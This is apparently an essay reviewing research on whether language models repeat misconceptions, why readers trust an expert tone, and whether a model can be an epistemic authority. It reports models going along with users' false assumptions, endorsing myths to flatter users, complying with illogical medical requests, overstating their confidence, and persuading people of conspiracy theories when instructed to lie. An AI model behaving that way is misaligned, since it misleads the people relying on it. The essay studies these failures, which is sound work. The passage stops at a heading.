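*When Machines Get It Wrong* (Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel, 2026) tested 178 people in Spain and the versions of GPT-4, Claude and Gemini available in May 2025 on 30 statements about autism. On average, the models were wrong 44.8% of the time and the people 36.2%. The models did well on myths that scientists have often debunked in print, such as the claim that screens cause autism, but did worse than people on claims that autistic people have no empathy or can't keep up at school. About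 a fifth of the participants were close to someone with autism and may have known better from experience, which a model can use only if somebody writes it down.

However, the researchers scored people and models differently. They counted a person as believing a myth only if the person agreed with it, but they converted each model's reply into a percentage of agreement. A cautious reply from a model may have counted partly as an error, while a neutral reply from a person did not. The study is therefore better evidence about which myths models get wrong than about whether people do better overall.

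Language models now make few errors on ordinary science. In *SciPredict* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 94% to 95% of about 1,350 questions about scientific background, though the questions did not target misconceptions. In *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), the psychologist Zhicheng Lin lists "training-data regurgitation" as a misconception about the models.

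### When the question assumes the myth

People seldom ask whether something is a myth unless they already suspect it. A teacher who believes in learning styles is more likely to ask for materials for her visual learners. *Large language models outperform humans in identifying neuromyths but show sycophantic behavior* (Richter, Spitzer and colleagues, 2025) tested three free chatbots on 20 myths about the brain and learning, using both kinds of question. When asked directly whether a statement was true, the models were wrong 26% to 27% of the time, while educators typically get 40% to 60% of such statements wrong. When the question assumed the myth was true, the models failed to point out the error 51% to 66% of the time.

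Richter and colleagues then added a request to base the answer on scientific evidence. This invites an answer in expert language, but it helped only slightly. A request to correct unsupported assumptions cut the failures to between 14% and 24%. So the models could identify most of the myths, but they often didn't correct them unless the user asked.

Richter and colleagues blame the models' tendency to flatter users, which researchers call sycophancy. The 100-document example suggests that a request for classroom materials may also lead a model to imitate teachers' lesson plans. In an earlier survey, 93% of British teachers and 96% of Dutch teachers believed in learning styles, and *From neuromyths to neuroscience literacy* reports that the idea is still common in teacher education. Teachers are experts on teaching, so a model that imitates their lesson plans will reproduce the myth, while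 one that imitates psychologists' reviews of the research will reject it.

Models that write out their reasoning before answering have the same weakness. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, built questions from about 13,000 claims, worded in ways that ranged from neutral to demanding an article in support of the claim. In December 2025, reasoning models failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims, and 37% to 70% when the wording was most insistent. Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 points, but it also made neutral answers rarer, so wrong answers were more definite.

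These figures overstate how often models repeat widespread misconceptions. Most of the claims came from a game that encouraged players to write statements that would fool others, so many are obscure. Also, a one-sided article that a model writes on request isn't necessarily an endorsement, although a reader who finds it elsewhere won't know how it was produced.

Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, found that methods which help models catch more false assumptions in questions also tend to make them reject more true ones. When Gemini 3 Flash used web search to check assumptions about cancer, it rejected 96% of the false ones but accepted only 31% of the true ones. From a sample of 100 real questions to chatbots, the researchers estimate that about 13% contain a false assumption. At those rates, if 1,000 questions contained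 one assumption each, the model would catch about 125 of the 130 false assumptions and wrongly reject about 600 of the 870 true ones. It accepted 76% of the true assumptions about simple facts on people and places, but it would still make more wrong corrections than right ones.

### Who decides what is a misconception

All of these tests depend on answer keys written by people, who can make mistakes. Two outside researchers who checked samples of TruthfulQA disagreed with 6% to 7% of its key, though Lin and colleagues suspected that some of the disagreements were the checkers' mistakes. The list of psychology myths is more doubtful. It labels as false the statement that psychiatric labels stigmatize and harm people, but *Who believes more myths about humans* points out that labels can be stigmatizing in some circumstances.

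An article in Communications of the ACM gives an example from mathematics. Asked what a fractal is, ChatGPT described a self-similar shape, one whose parts resemble the whole. Only after further questions did it move towards the stricter definition given by Benoit Mandelbrot, who coined the word. He defined a fractal as a shape whose Hausdorff dimension, which measures how much detail appears as one zooms in, is greater than its topological dimension, which is 1 for any ordinary curve. A straight line is self-similar, since every piece of it is a shorter line, but both its dimensions are 1, so it is not a fractal. The Koch curve, an infinitely crinkled line, consists of four copies of itself at a third of the size. Its Hausdorff dimension is log 4 / log 3, or about 1.26, so it is a fractal.

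According to the article, this happens because a model learns from the majority of its examples, and rigorous statements are usually in the minority. The article acknowledges that its examples are cherry-picked, and the Mandelbrot example is less clear-cut than it looks. Mandelbrot later found his strict definition too narrow and offered a looser one based on self-similarity, which was close to ChatGPT's first answer.

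According to the article, ChatGPT explained quantum measurement using the Copenhagen interpretation, in which measuring a particle makes its quantum state collapse. It did not mention the many-worlds interpretation, in which every possible outcome occurs in its own branch of reality. The article treats this as a bias towards the majority view on an open question. Deutsch is one of the best-known defenders of many worlds, so for him the model would be repeating a misconception that experts share. A model that describes science as working by induction would likewise agree with most philosophers and make what he regards as a basic mistake.

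Deutsch is a fallibilist, so he can't let a vote among experts settle such cases. But nobody can count errors without an agreed answer, so the tests cover only mistakes that someone has already corrected in print, and a model could have learned those corrections. The tests leave out the errors everybody still makes, the ones a model is most likely to repeat.

Researchers could get around this problem by using a historical case. The list of 50 psychology myths includes the claim that stress is the main cause of ulcers. Many doctors believed this until the 1980s, when Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that a bacterium caused most ulcers. Developers could train a model only on text from before that discovery and ask it what causes ulcers. It would almost certainly answer that stress is the main cause. A more interesting test would be to give the model the biopsy reports Warren had and see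 whether it could identify anything wrong with that answer.

### From repeating an error to entrenching it

Justice Everywhere describes how a model that repeats an error might also entrench it. In July 2025 ChatGPT gave the false answer that nobody says "Beam us up, Scotty" in any version of *Star Trek*, although Captain Kirk says it in the animated series. A researcher who already believed this might once have found the mistake by going through the transcripts, but now he may ask ChatGPT instead and become more confident in the error.

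The post's other, more serious example is that chatbots tend to present John Stuart Mill as holding that people should always do whatever has the best consequences. This is the standard reading, but it does not fit Mill's statement that some acts are admirable without being obligatory. If students take the standard reading as settled, fewer of them will look for the passages that count against it.

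Search engines may be no better, though. When an early version of ChatGPT endorsed learning styles, the first Google result for the term did too. Someone who switched from Google to ChatGPT would have been no worse informed about learning styles, and better informed about subliminal advertising if the search results repeated that myth.

### Different models, the same mistakes

Someone who doubts a model's answer can ask another model, but this is less useful if both make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from picking at random among the three wrong options. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if different companies had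 built them.

Random picking is a low standard of comparison, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose that, of the people who get a question wrong, 70% choose one option, 20% another and 10% the last. Two of them who have never met will still agree

0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 54%

of the time. The 60% figure is therefore no proof that models copy one another. But it does suggest that the same wrong answers attract different models, as one would expect of widespread misconceptions. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, adds the caution that some patterns in multiple-choice tests come from a preference for particular answer letters, though in that study the effect depended on one small model.

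Polling many models doesn't remove the errors they share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but that answer often lost the vote.

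Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the answer is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose that two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept only 4%. In one set of measurements, which read models' judgements from their internal activity, Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. With those correlations, two models from the same family would both accept 9.8% of false claims, and two from different families would both accept 8.2%. Choosing a more accurate second model helps more than choosing one from a different family. If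 the second model accepted only 10% of false claims, both would accept 6.3%, even with the higher correlation.

When models make the same mistake, their agreement could look like independent confirmation and help the mistake last. But textbooks also copy one another's mistakes, and none of these studies compares models with textbooks.

### Model-written text as training data

People publish model-written text, and developers may then train new models on it. Dan Brown, who ran the Waterloo study with Khatun, told the University of Waterloo that most other models are trained on output from OpenAI's models. He said this "weird recycling" makes them all repeat the same problems.

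Whether recycling makes a misconception more common depends on how the first model answers. Suppose a model adds another 100 documents to the earlier 100, of which 70 were mistaken.

| How the model answers | Mistaken among its 100 | Mistaken among all 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the whole collection | 70 | 70% |
| Always picks the likeliest claim | 100 | 85% |
| Writes as the specialists do | 10 | 40% |

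A model that always repeats the majority view adds to that majority in the text the next model learns from. If a model follows the specialists instead, its output makes the misconception a minority view in that text, and a later model that repeats each view as often as it appears there will be right more often than not.

Writing in an expert style creates a further danger, because a later model can favour the specialists' documents only if it can tell them from the rest. Suppose it uses style to do this, and the 100 new documents have the specialists' style but the whole collection's error rate. Then 120 documents look like specialists' work, and 72 of them are mistaken. A model that imitates them will err 60% of the time instead of 10%. Developers could prevent this by identifying specialists' work by where it appeared, or by filtering out text that models wrote.

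These calculations show what could happen, and Brown's remark describes a practice in 2023 without measuring its effect. Newer models err less often on common myths, which suggests that any such feedback has so far been weaker than developers' efforts to correct it, at least for well-known myths.

### Flattering users and changing their minds

The philosopher Lucy Osler argued in 2026 that a chatbot can help sustain false beliefs that start with the user, because it accepts what the user says and builds on it. An encyclopedia can't do this, since it gives every reader the same article.

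Early models were also more likely to endorse common misconceptions when the user appeared to be less educated, according to a research review that Willison quotes in *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them*. A model that predicts text might well do this, since people who share a misconception often write to one another. Where this happens, the people least able to spot mistakes are shown the most of them. Mass General Brigham's *Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts* reports a related failure, in which models went along with illogical medical requests although they had the knowledge to object.

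However, chatbots can argue people out of false beliefs. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published an experiment in *Science* in which people described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 then replied to those reasons in a short conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. The chatbot's ability to respond to each person's own reasons, which also makes flattery possible, helped it correct false beliefs here.

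A later experiment, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), found that several leading models could substantially raise belief in conspiracy theories, as well as lower it, when their instructions allowed lying. People whose chatbot had promoted a conspiracy theory rated the chatbot as more informative, and reported more trust in AI, than people whose chatbot had argued against one. An instruction to give only accurate information made the promotion much less effective, and GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote conspiracies.

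These experiments show that models can do more than reinforce what people already believe. They are weaker evidence about ordinary use, because the researchers told the models which side to argue. People who don't suspect that a belief is false won't ask for a rebuttal, and the results of Richter and colleagues suggest that they often won't get one. Conspiracy theories are also relatively easy for models to correct, since many rebuttals have been published and even the GPT-3.5 model of 2023 rejected most of these theories.

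### What a direct test would need

To test directly whether models entrench misconceptions, researchers would first have to ask people whether they believe each of a mixture of misconceptions and true statements, and how confident they are. Without the true statements, people who had just become sceptical of everything would seem to have improved. The researchers would then set a practical task that involves some of the misconceptions, such as planning a lesson, and randomly assign people to use a language model, a search engine without AI answers, or neither. They should not reveal that the study is about myths, because participants might then ask about the myths directly.

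They would measure beliefs again right after the task and some months later. To find out whether a misconception had become harder to correct, they could then show everyone who still held it the same correction and compare how many changed their minds. They should also report results separately for misconceptions the model repeats and those it corrects, because an overall average could hide the harm done by repeating them.

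Such a study would have to be large. Suppose that 30% of the people who used a search engine ended up believing a particular myth, and 35% of those who used a model. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about

7.84 × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.35 × 0.65) / 0.05² ≈ 1,370

people in each of those groups.

Such an experiment would not measure the effects of text that models add to the internet. To measure those, researchers could sample new documents every year and count how many state each misconception. They would compare misconceptions that models usually repeat with equally common ones that models usually correct. If models entrench errors, the misconceptions they repeat should become less common more slowly.

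## Whether an expert tone is evidence that an answer is right

A misconception that a model repeats does little harm if nobody believes it. According to step 4 of the argument, readers will believe it because they take an expert tone as a sign of truth. That habit is sensible with human writers. With a model, it fails only if wrong answers sound as expert as right ones, and it then does harm only if readers keep relying on it.

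### What an expert tone is worth

Someone who writes fluently about blood pressure drugs has usually spent years studying medicine. The vocabulary is hard to learn without the medicine, because learning when doctors call a drug "contraindicated" mostly means learning which patients it harms. Specialists also have colleagues who would notice a blunder. Cranks can learn the style, and experts who write in it can still be wrong. But an expert tone is some evidence that an answer is right, as long as right answers have it more often than wrong ones.

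Bayes' rule gives the strength of this evidence:

odds of being right, given the tone = odds beforehand × (share of right answers with the tone / share of wrong answers with it)

Suppose that half of the human answers to some question are right, and that 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones sound expert. An expert tone is then twice as common among right answers as among wrong ones, so it raises the odds that an answer is right from 1:1 to 2:1, a probability of 67%. An answer without the tone has only a 25% chance of being right. These probabilities are frequencies, so Deutsch could accept the calculation even though he denies that evidence makes a theory probable.

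Now suppose that a language model is also right half the time, but that 98% of both its right and its wrong answers sound expert. The ratio is 1, so the probability that an expert-sounding answer is right stays at 50%. A reader who judges the model as she would a person will be 67% confident in that answer when she should be 50% confident.

A model that sounds equally expert whether it is right or wrong can still be reliable. If it were right 90% of the time, its expert-sounding answers would also be right 90% of the time. A reader who started from even odds and judged only by tone would trust those answers too little, and the tone wouldn't help her identify the 10% that were wrong.

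Once readers can't tell who wrote a text, an expert tone also becomes weaker evidence that a human expert is right. If half the answers came from people and half from models, with the figures above, 89% of right answers and 69% of wrong ones would sound expert. An expert tone would then raise the probability that an answer is right only from 50% to 56%.

Magnus's *On trusting chatbots* surveys how people decide whether to believe more familiar sources, and argues that chatbots present a new challenge. An answer can be fluent without being accurate, as when GPT-5.1 repeated unorthodox physics for Collins, Grote and colleagues. The 98% figure is only an illustration, however. Models sometimes say they are unsure, and if they did so mainly when they were wrong, their tone would be useful evidence of whether an answer is right.

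### Whether readers go by style

Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, suggests that fluency and an authoritative tone may make a model's inventions persuasive, but says this still needs testing. A good test would keep the information the same and change only the wording. *Chatbots language design* (2021) did this for tourist advice. The researchers wrote pairs of replies with the same content in different registers, and asked people to rate them for appropriateness, credibility and overall experience. Register affected how good people thought the replies were. But the replies in each pair were equally accurate, so the study doesn't show whether a suitable register makes people accept mistakes.

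More recent experiments have used false answers, but most vary friendliness rather than expertise. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which 477 people tried what they thought was a new AI health assistant. It gave them false information in a more or a less conversational style. People found the more conversational version more credible, even when it made absurd claims, such as that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy. In *The Decision to Verify*, by Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), 199 people answered six factual questions with help from a warm or a neutral chatbot, which gave each person three right answers and three wrong ones. People agreed with the wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm.

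These results support the general idea that style affects belief, but they are not direct evidence about expert tone, because a warm, chatty reply does not sound like a medical journal. Politeness may even help readers. In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin gave people a difficult quiz and found that a polite chatbot made them less susceptible to its false answers.

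The reasons readers give for trusting a chatbot may be the best evidence that they go by something like expert tone. Yazan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Mayerhofer and others in which people who mainly used a chatbot were more confident even when their accuracy was low. Several thought the chatbot was more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable" or "made sense". But whether an answer makes sense depends on more than its tone, and readers who reject answers that don't make sense will avoid some errors.

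Readers may also take length for expertise. Workplace Insight's *ChatGPT produces half-baked answers most of the time* (2024) reports on a Purdue University study of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions. The answers tended to be wordier than human ones, and 52% contained errors, but people often trusted them because they were polite and well written. The answers differed from human ones in many ways, so the study can't isolate the effect of length. Mark Steyvers and colleagues isolated it in a 2025 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence* and found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate.

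*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found no evidence that persuasive or story-like explanations substantially changed how well people's confidence matched their accuracy.

### Confidence that readers can see

The largest of these experiments tested explicit signs of confidence. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question about gardening, physics or medicine. Each answer was either right or badly wrong. The wrong answers told people to water a snake plant every day, multiplied a force by a mass instead of dividing, or gave a starting dose of a blood pressure drug that was five times too high. Some people also saw a sign of high or low confidence, such as a label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or wording like "Plant experts agree on the best care". The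 researchers assigned these signs at random, so the signs did not indicate whether an answer was right.

People rated the accuracy of answers on a five-point scale, and marking an answer as high confidence rather than low raised its rating about as much as being correct did. Right answers averaged 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63, a gap so small that a random rating of a right answer would be higher than a random rating of a wrong one only about 55% of the time. Answers marked as high confidence averaged 3.77 and those marked as low confidence 3.62, and this difference was much the same for right and wrong answers.

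These results support only part of step 4. People were bad at recognising errors, and they rated answers slightly higher when they were marked as more confident, even though the marks were meaningless. But an answer marked 30% confident got nearly the same rating as one marked 85%, so most of people's trust must have come from something else, perhaps their past experience of chatbots or how plausible the answer looked. They also saw only a screenshot and could not ask a follow-up question.

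The effect on people's confidence in themselves may matter more. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), people answered questions before and after seeing a model's answer. Seeing the answer raised their accuracy by 5.6 percentage points, but their confidence rose more, so their overconfidence increased by 4.2 points. When they also saw how confident the model was, their accuracy rose by 7.1 points and their overconfidence by 7.6. The extra increase in overconfidence is probably not due to chance, though the extra gain in accuracy could easily be.

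A model's stated confidence would help readers more if it were accurate. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) reports research in which models overestimated their own accuracy by 20 to 60 points, and their confidence fell more slowly than their accuracy as questions got harder. Newer models may do better, but readers can't know how much to subtract from the confidence a model states.

### When people stop saying "I don't know"

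Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied whether people choose to answer a question at all. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked six questions about small details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and participants could always decline to answer. They chose details that the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

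In the third experiment, some participants could ask the AI for advice and others could not. Half of each group earned ten cents for a right answer and lost ten cents for a wrong one.

| | "I don't know" | Right answers | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 17% | 28% | 30 |
| AI, no money at stake | 1% | 10% | 76 |
| No AI, money at stake | 21% | 33% | 38 |
| AI, money at stake | 2% | 17% | 74 |

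With AI advice, people almost never said they didn't know, gave far fewer right answers and felt much more confident. When money was at stake, they were a little more careful. They asked for advice on an average of 4.9 of the six questions, rather than 5.4, and got more answers right. In the last experiment, the advice appeared unasked, as AI summaries do in search results. The share of "I don't know" replies still fell from 35% to 1% when no money was at stake.

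These are large effects, but the experiments don't show that tone caused them. Marcoccia and colleagues did not compare fluent advice with clumsy advice, and people may have followed the AI because they expected it to know about films. Outside the experiment, that expectation would often be reasonable. GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed on the hardest question, but they often got the others right. The experiments show how people respond to a source that is much worse than they expect, and how little they notice the problem while using it.

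### Readers who check

Readers do better when they can check an answer. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), 192 people saw a model's answers to eight hard medical questions and could follow its links or search Google. Half of the answers were wrong. People who weren't told how uncertain the model was agreed with about 83% of the right answers and 52% of the wrong ones. So about 61% of the answers they accepted were right, compared with 50% if they had accepted every answer. That is still poor protection against a wrong medical answer.

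Most people say they check a chatbot's answers at least sometimes. In a survey of 1,000 American AI users by Warren and colleagues, 39 said they never did and 14 said they always did. About 81% had noticed at least one inaccurate answer in the previous month. People may overstate how careful they are, so Yazan and colleagues recorded the web pages their participants visited. Some participants checked every answer and others checked none, and the choice depended more on how much they already trusted chatbots than on the particular answer. Some of those who checked every answer ended up rejecting correct ones.

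How people check an answer also matters. In the same experiment, people who consulted another AI source tended to be more accurate, while those who used ordinary web search did not. This may be because more capable participants preferred AI sources, and a second model is less helpful when both models share a misconception. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments by Aslett and others on false news, in which searching for more information made people 18% to 22% more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true.

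Someone who can neither check a claim nor recall anything about it has to judge it by the argument made for it. Costello and colleagues found that this offers little protection against false claims. In experiments with 3,996 Americans, models arguing for conspiracy theories were not consistently less persuasive than models arguing against them, although the arguments against produced more of the large changes of mind.

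### Whether warnings and hedges help

A warning under every answer, like an expert tone in every answer, can't help readers tell good answers from bad. In Liao and Sundar's experiment, a small icon warning that the information might be wrong did not make people more sceptical. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button to check the claim. Nearly half of those offered the button clicked it. Some of those who clicked were probably more doubtful to begin with, so the button may have lowered trust by less than the comparison suggests.

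Hedging is more useful if the model hedges more often when it is wrong than when it is right. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and hedges on 60% of its wrong answers but only 10% of its right ones. Its hedged answers are right 60% of the time, and the rest about 95%. A reader who checked only the hedged answers would check 15 of every 100 answers and catch six of the ten errors.

In practice, the signals are less selective and people respond to them in odd ways. Villavicencio and colleagues tested three displays of uncertainty: a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, and red shading on uncertain words. None improved accuracy, which was 66% without a display and between 62% and 65% with one. The shading made people agree with the model more often. The diagram made them check less, and they followed links for 32% of answers, down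 from 56%. One participant saw no need to check because the tool seemed to "summarize all key information". The researchers suspect that the model's overconfident scores were part of the problem.

Plain words may work better. Villavicencio and colleagues also describe a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and others, in which answers that began "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on the model when it was wrong. The impersonal wording "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective. Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording of explanations to the model's internal confidence, which helped readers tell right answers from wrong ones. So hedged wording can improve readers' judgement, but only if the model hedges when its answer is likely to be wrong. Otherwise, hedging lowers trust in good and bad answers alike, as the low-confidence signs did in the experiment by Warren and colleagues.

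Readers also disagree about what a confidence score means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight people. Some took the score as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the proportion of the answer that was right or that came from its source. One thought that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to, which is the opposite of what the score's designers intended.

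### What people might learn over months of use

People in these experiments typically spent a few minutes to half an hour with a chatbot they had never used. Regular users see the results of some of the advice they follow, and they do respond to feedback. When Warren and colleagues told participants whether the answer had been right, the earlier effects of labels and percentages disappeared. Among people who had seen a sign of confidence, trust rose by 0.45 points on the five-point scale if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 points, about three times as much, if it was wrong.

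The researchers told everyone the truth, but in ordinary life people discover only some errors, so experience may not correct their overconfidence in models. If a model is wrong 10% of the time and its user discovers one error in five, she will see it fail in only 2% of cases and may come to trust it as if it were 98% reliable. She will discover the error about the snake plant because the plant will die. A teacher who plans lessons around learning styles may never discover the mistake, because her pupils will still learn something and her colleagues believe in learning styles too.

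## When a source deserves to be treated as an authority

That teacher can't tell when to believe a language model from its expert tone or from a few months of use, so she needs some other reason to believe it. By contrast, she takes the pills her doctor prescribes without reading the trials, because she thinks his word is in itself a good reason to believe they will help. Philosophers call such a source an epistemic authority, and they disagree about whether a language model could be one. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, an October entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says the subject is not yet an established field. He treats it as an open question whether people are justified in basing beliefs on what AI systems produce and, if so, what justifies them.

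### Judging a source by its record

The simplest case for trusting a model comes from reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if the process behind it usually produces true beliefs. Beisbart's example is AlphaFold 2, a program that has predicted the three-dimensional shapes of more than 200 million proteins. Comparisons with data indicate that a high fraction of these predictions are highly accurate. Beisbart therefore thinks it fair to say that we are justified in believing AlphaFold's next prediction, at least as a close approximation. We can accept this without settling whether AlphaFold understands proteins.

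Some philosophers would go further and call such a program an expert or an authority. Alvin Goldman (2018) defines expertise by what experts can do for laypeople with their special knowledge or skill. According to 1000-Word Philosophy's *Expertise* (2018), he counts algorithms such as Google's search engine as experts. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) reply to the philosopher Boisseau, who rejects the comparison between AI and human experts. They argue that AI can be a source of epistemic authority, and that something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

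A source's record justifies trusting it only if that record carries over to the next question. Suppose a model answers 98% of questions about common drugs correctly but only 40% of questions about rare ones. If one question in twenty concerns a rare drug, its overall record is 95%, and that figure will badly mislead a patient who takes a rare drug. *Trustworthy experts and untrustworthy experts*, which compares people with machines, says that true expertise occurs in regular environments, where experts have had a long time to learn how things are related. Protein chemistry is regular in this sense, but people ask chatbots about almost everything. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, add that judging a computer system's reliability requires considering who is using it and what is at stake.

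Deutsch would object to inferring the next success from past ones, because that is induction. He could still trust AlphaFold if he had an explanation of why it works and where it would stop working, just as he knew why the calendar for 2000 would not begin "19". In practice, his position is close to that of a careful reliabilist, who needs some theory of what makes a question hard for the model to judge which past questions resemble the new one.

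### Whether a model can testify

Reliabilists treat a model much like an instrument, but the model's users are more likely to feel that it is telling them things. People learn most of what they know by being told. Almost everyone, for example, knows their date of birth only from a relative or a certificate.

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) describes several accounts of why trusting experts is reasonable. John Hardwig thinks that laypeople can gain knowledge from experts, but that their trust is necessarily blind. Tyler Burge holds that we are entitled to accept what others present to us as true unless we have stronger reasons not to. Richard Foley agrees that we can reasonably let other people influence us without special evidence that they are reliable, partly because they are similar to us. That reason is hard to apply to a language model, which learned about the world in a very different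 way.

Burge's principle might give us a reason to believe a model's statements, but new information can easily defeat that reason. Goldman imagines a driver resting in a parked car with her eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. She may believe him until she opens her eyes and sees that he is wearing a blindfold. Learning how language models work can have the same effect, since a model's descriptions don't come from its own observation either. But the man's descriptions would be credible again if he were repeating what a sighted friend told him over the phone, and a model's statements can be credible in a similar way when it passes on what astronomers have written.

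The phone call also bears on the objection that a speaker must understand what he says. A receptionist can read out a test result that means nothing to her, and the patient still learns it. But someone at the laboratory understood the result. When a model answers a question that no document covers, there may be no one who understood the answer.

Another objection is that a model can't be held responsible for what it says. A doctor who tells a patient that a dose is safe vouches for it and can lose her licence if she is careless, but a model has no licence to lose. Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, argues that the accepted account of science, which depends on networks of trust between responsible scientists, does not fit AI systems whose workings nobody can fully grasp. Perc denies that language models are epistemic agents because they don't form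 beliefs. Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google DeepMind take the opposite view in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), arguing that models increasingly function as agents that pursue epistemic goals and shape what people know. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* offers a compromise, in which philosophers reason about an AI as if it were a human witness without claiming that it is one.

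These are reasons not to call a model's answers testimony, but people also learn from thermometers, whose readings aren't testimony either. If Burge is right, we may trust other people by default but need evidence that an instrument works, so we would need such evidence for a model if we treated it as an instrument. A hospital could instead vouch for a model's answers and accept the blame for its mistakes, though the patient would then be trusting the hospital.

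### How a novice can choose between experts

Goldman's essay is about how a novice can decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. He considers five kinds of evidence, beginning with the experts' arguments. The novice usually can't judge their technical premises, but she may notice that one expert answers every objection and the other does not, which Goldman treats as modest evidence of greater expertise. He warns that quick, smooth replies are poor evidence of expertise, because skilled debaters and coached witnesses give them too. A language model replies this way to almost everything, so its user would learn more by asking it to argue for the opposite answer. If the second case is as good as the first, she has learned that the model is skilled at arguing but little about which answer is right.

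The novice can also ask whether other experts agree. Goldman points out that a guru's followers add nothing to the guru's word if they believe whatever he believes, and he shows why with Bayes' rule. When experts X and Y both accept a claim H, the odds that H is true rise by a factor of

[P(X accepts, if H is true) / P(X accepts, if H is false)] × [P(Y agrees with X, if H is true) / P(Y agrees with X, if H is false)]

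Y's opinion helps us judge whether X is right only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. A blind follower agrees either way, so the ratio of those two probabilities is 1.

The same reasoning applies to asking a model twice. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a model accepts 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones. If the model accepts the claim, the probability that the claim is true rises to 82%. The table gives the probability after a second opinion that agrees.

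| Second opinion | Agrees when the first is right | Agrees when the first is wrong | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, always repeats itself | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| Same model, wavers when wrong | 98% | 70% | 86% |
| Model from another family | 90% | 41% | 91% |
| Fully independent source | 90% | 20% | 95% |

The 41% follows from the correlation that Gorbett and colleagues measured between families of models, and the other figures are illustrative. Models sometimes change their answers when they are guessing, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for the same person's birthday. Asking again can therefore expose an invented fact, but it is much less likely to expose a widespread misconception, which the model may repeat every time.

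Goldman also allows the novice to rely on other people's assessments of an expert, including degrees and licences. An exam result is weaker evidence of expertise for a model than for a person. A doctor who passes her finals has also spent years with patients, while a model may pass because the questions were in its training data. A better credential would be a report from specialists who had tested the model on new questions in their own field. Goldman adds that people trained by proven experts probably have similar expertise. This inference is weaker for the successor to a proven model, since new training can make a model worse at some tasks while improving it at others.

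A novice should also consider what an expert stands to gain. Goldman cites an analysis of published studies of new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A model has no money at stake, but its developers do, and training it on people's preferences can encourage flattery. A user can reduce flattery by not revealing which answer she hopes for.

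Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence of all. A novice can sometimes use them even if she couldn't judge the expert's answers when they were given, because some answers become easy to check later. In 2000 an ordinary person could only guess whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to look up and see. Similarly, a driver can tell whether a mechanic's repair worked.

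Users can check a model's answers about repairs, computer programs and forecasts against what happens. If 100 answers of one kind all turn out to be right, the error rate on such questions is probably below 3%, since a model with a 3% error rate would answer all 100 correctly only about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). But a student can't test a model's interpretation of John Stuart Mill this way, because no event will show whether it is correct.

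Goldman calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed". *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic and argues that in difficult cases novices can't apply such criteria well enough to reach better-justified beliefs. A novice who asks a chatbot to apply them must also decide whether to trust the chatbot.

### Popper's alternative to authority

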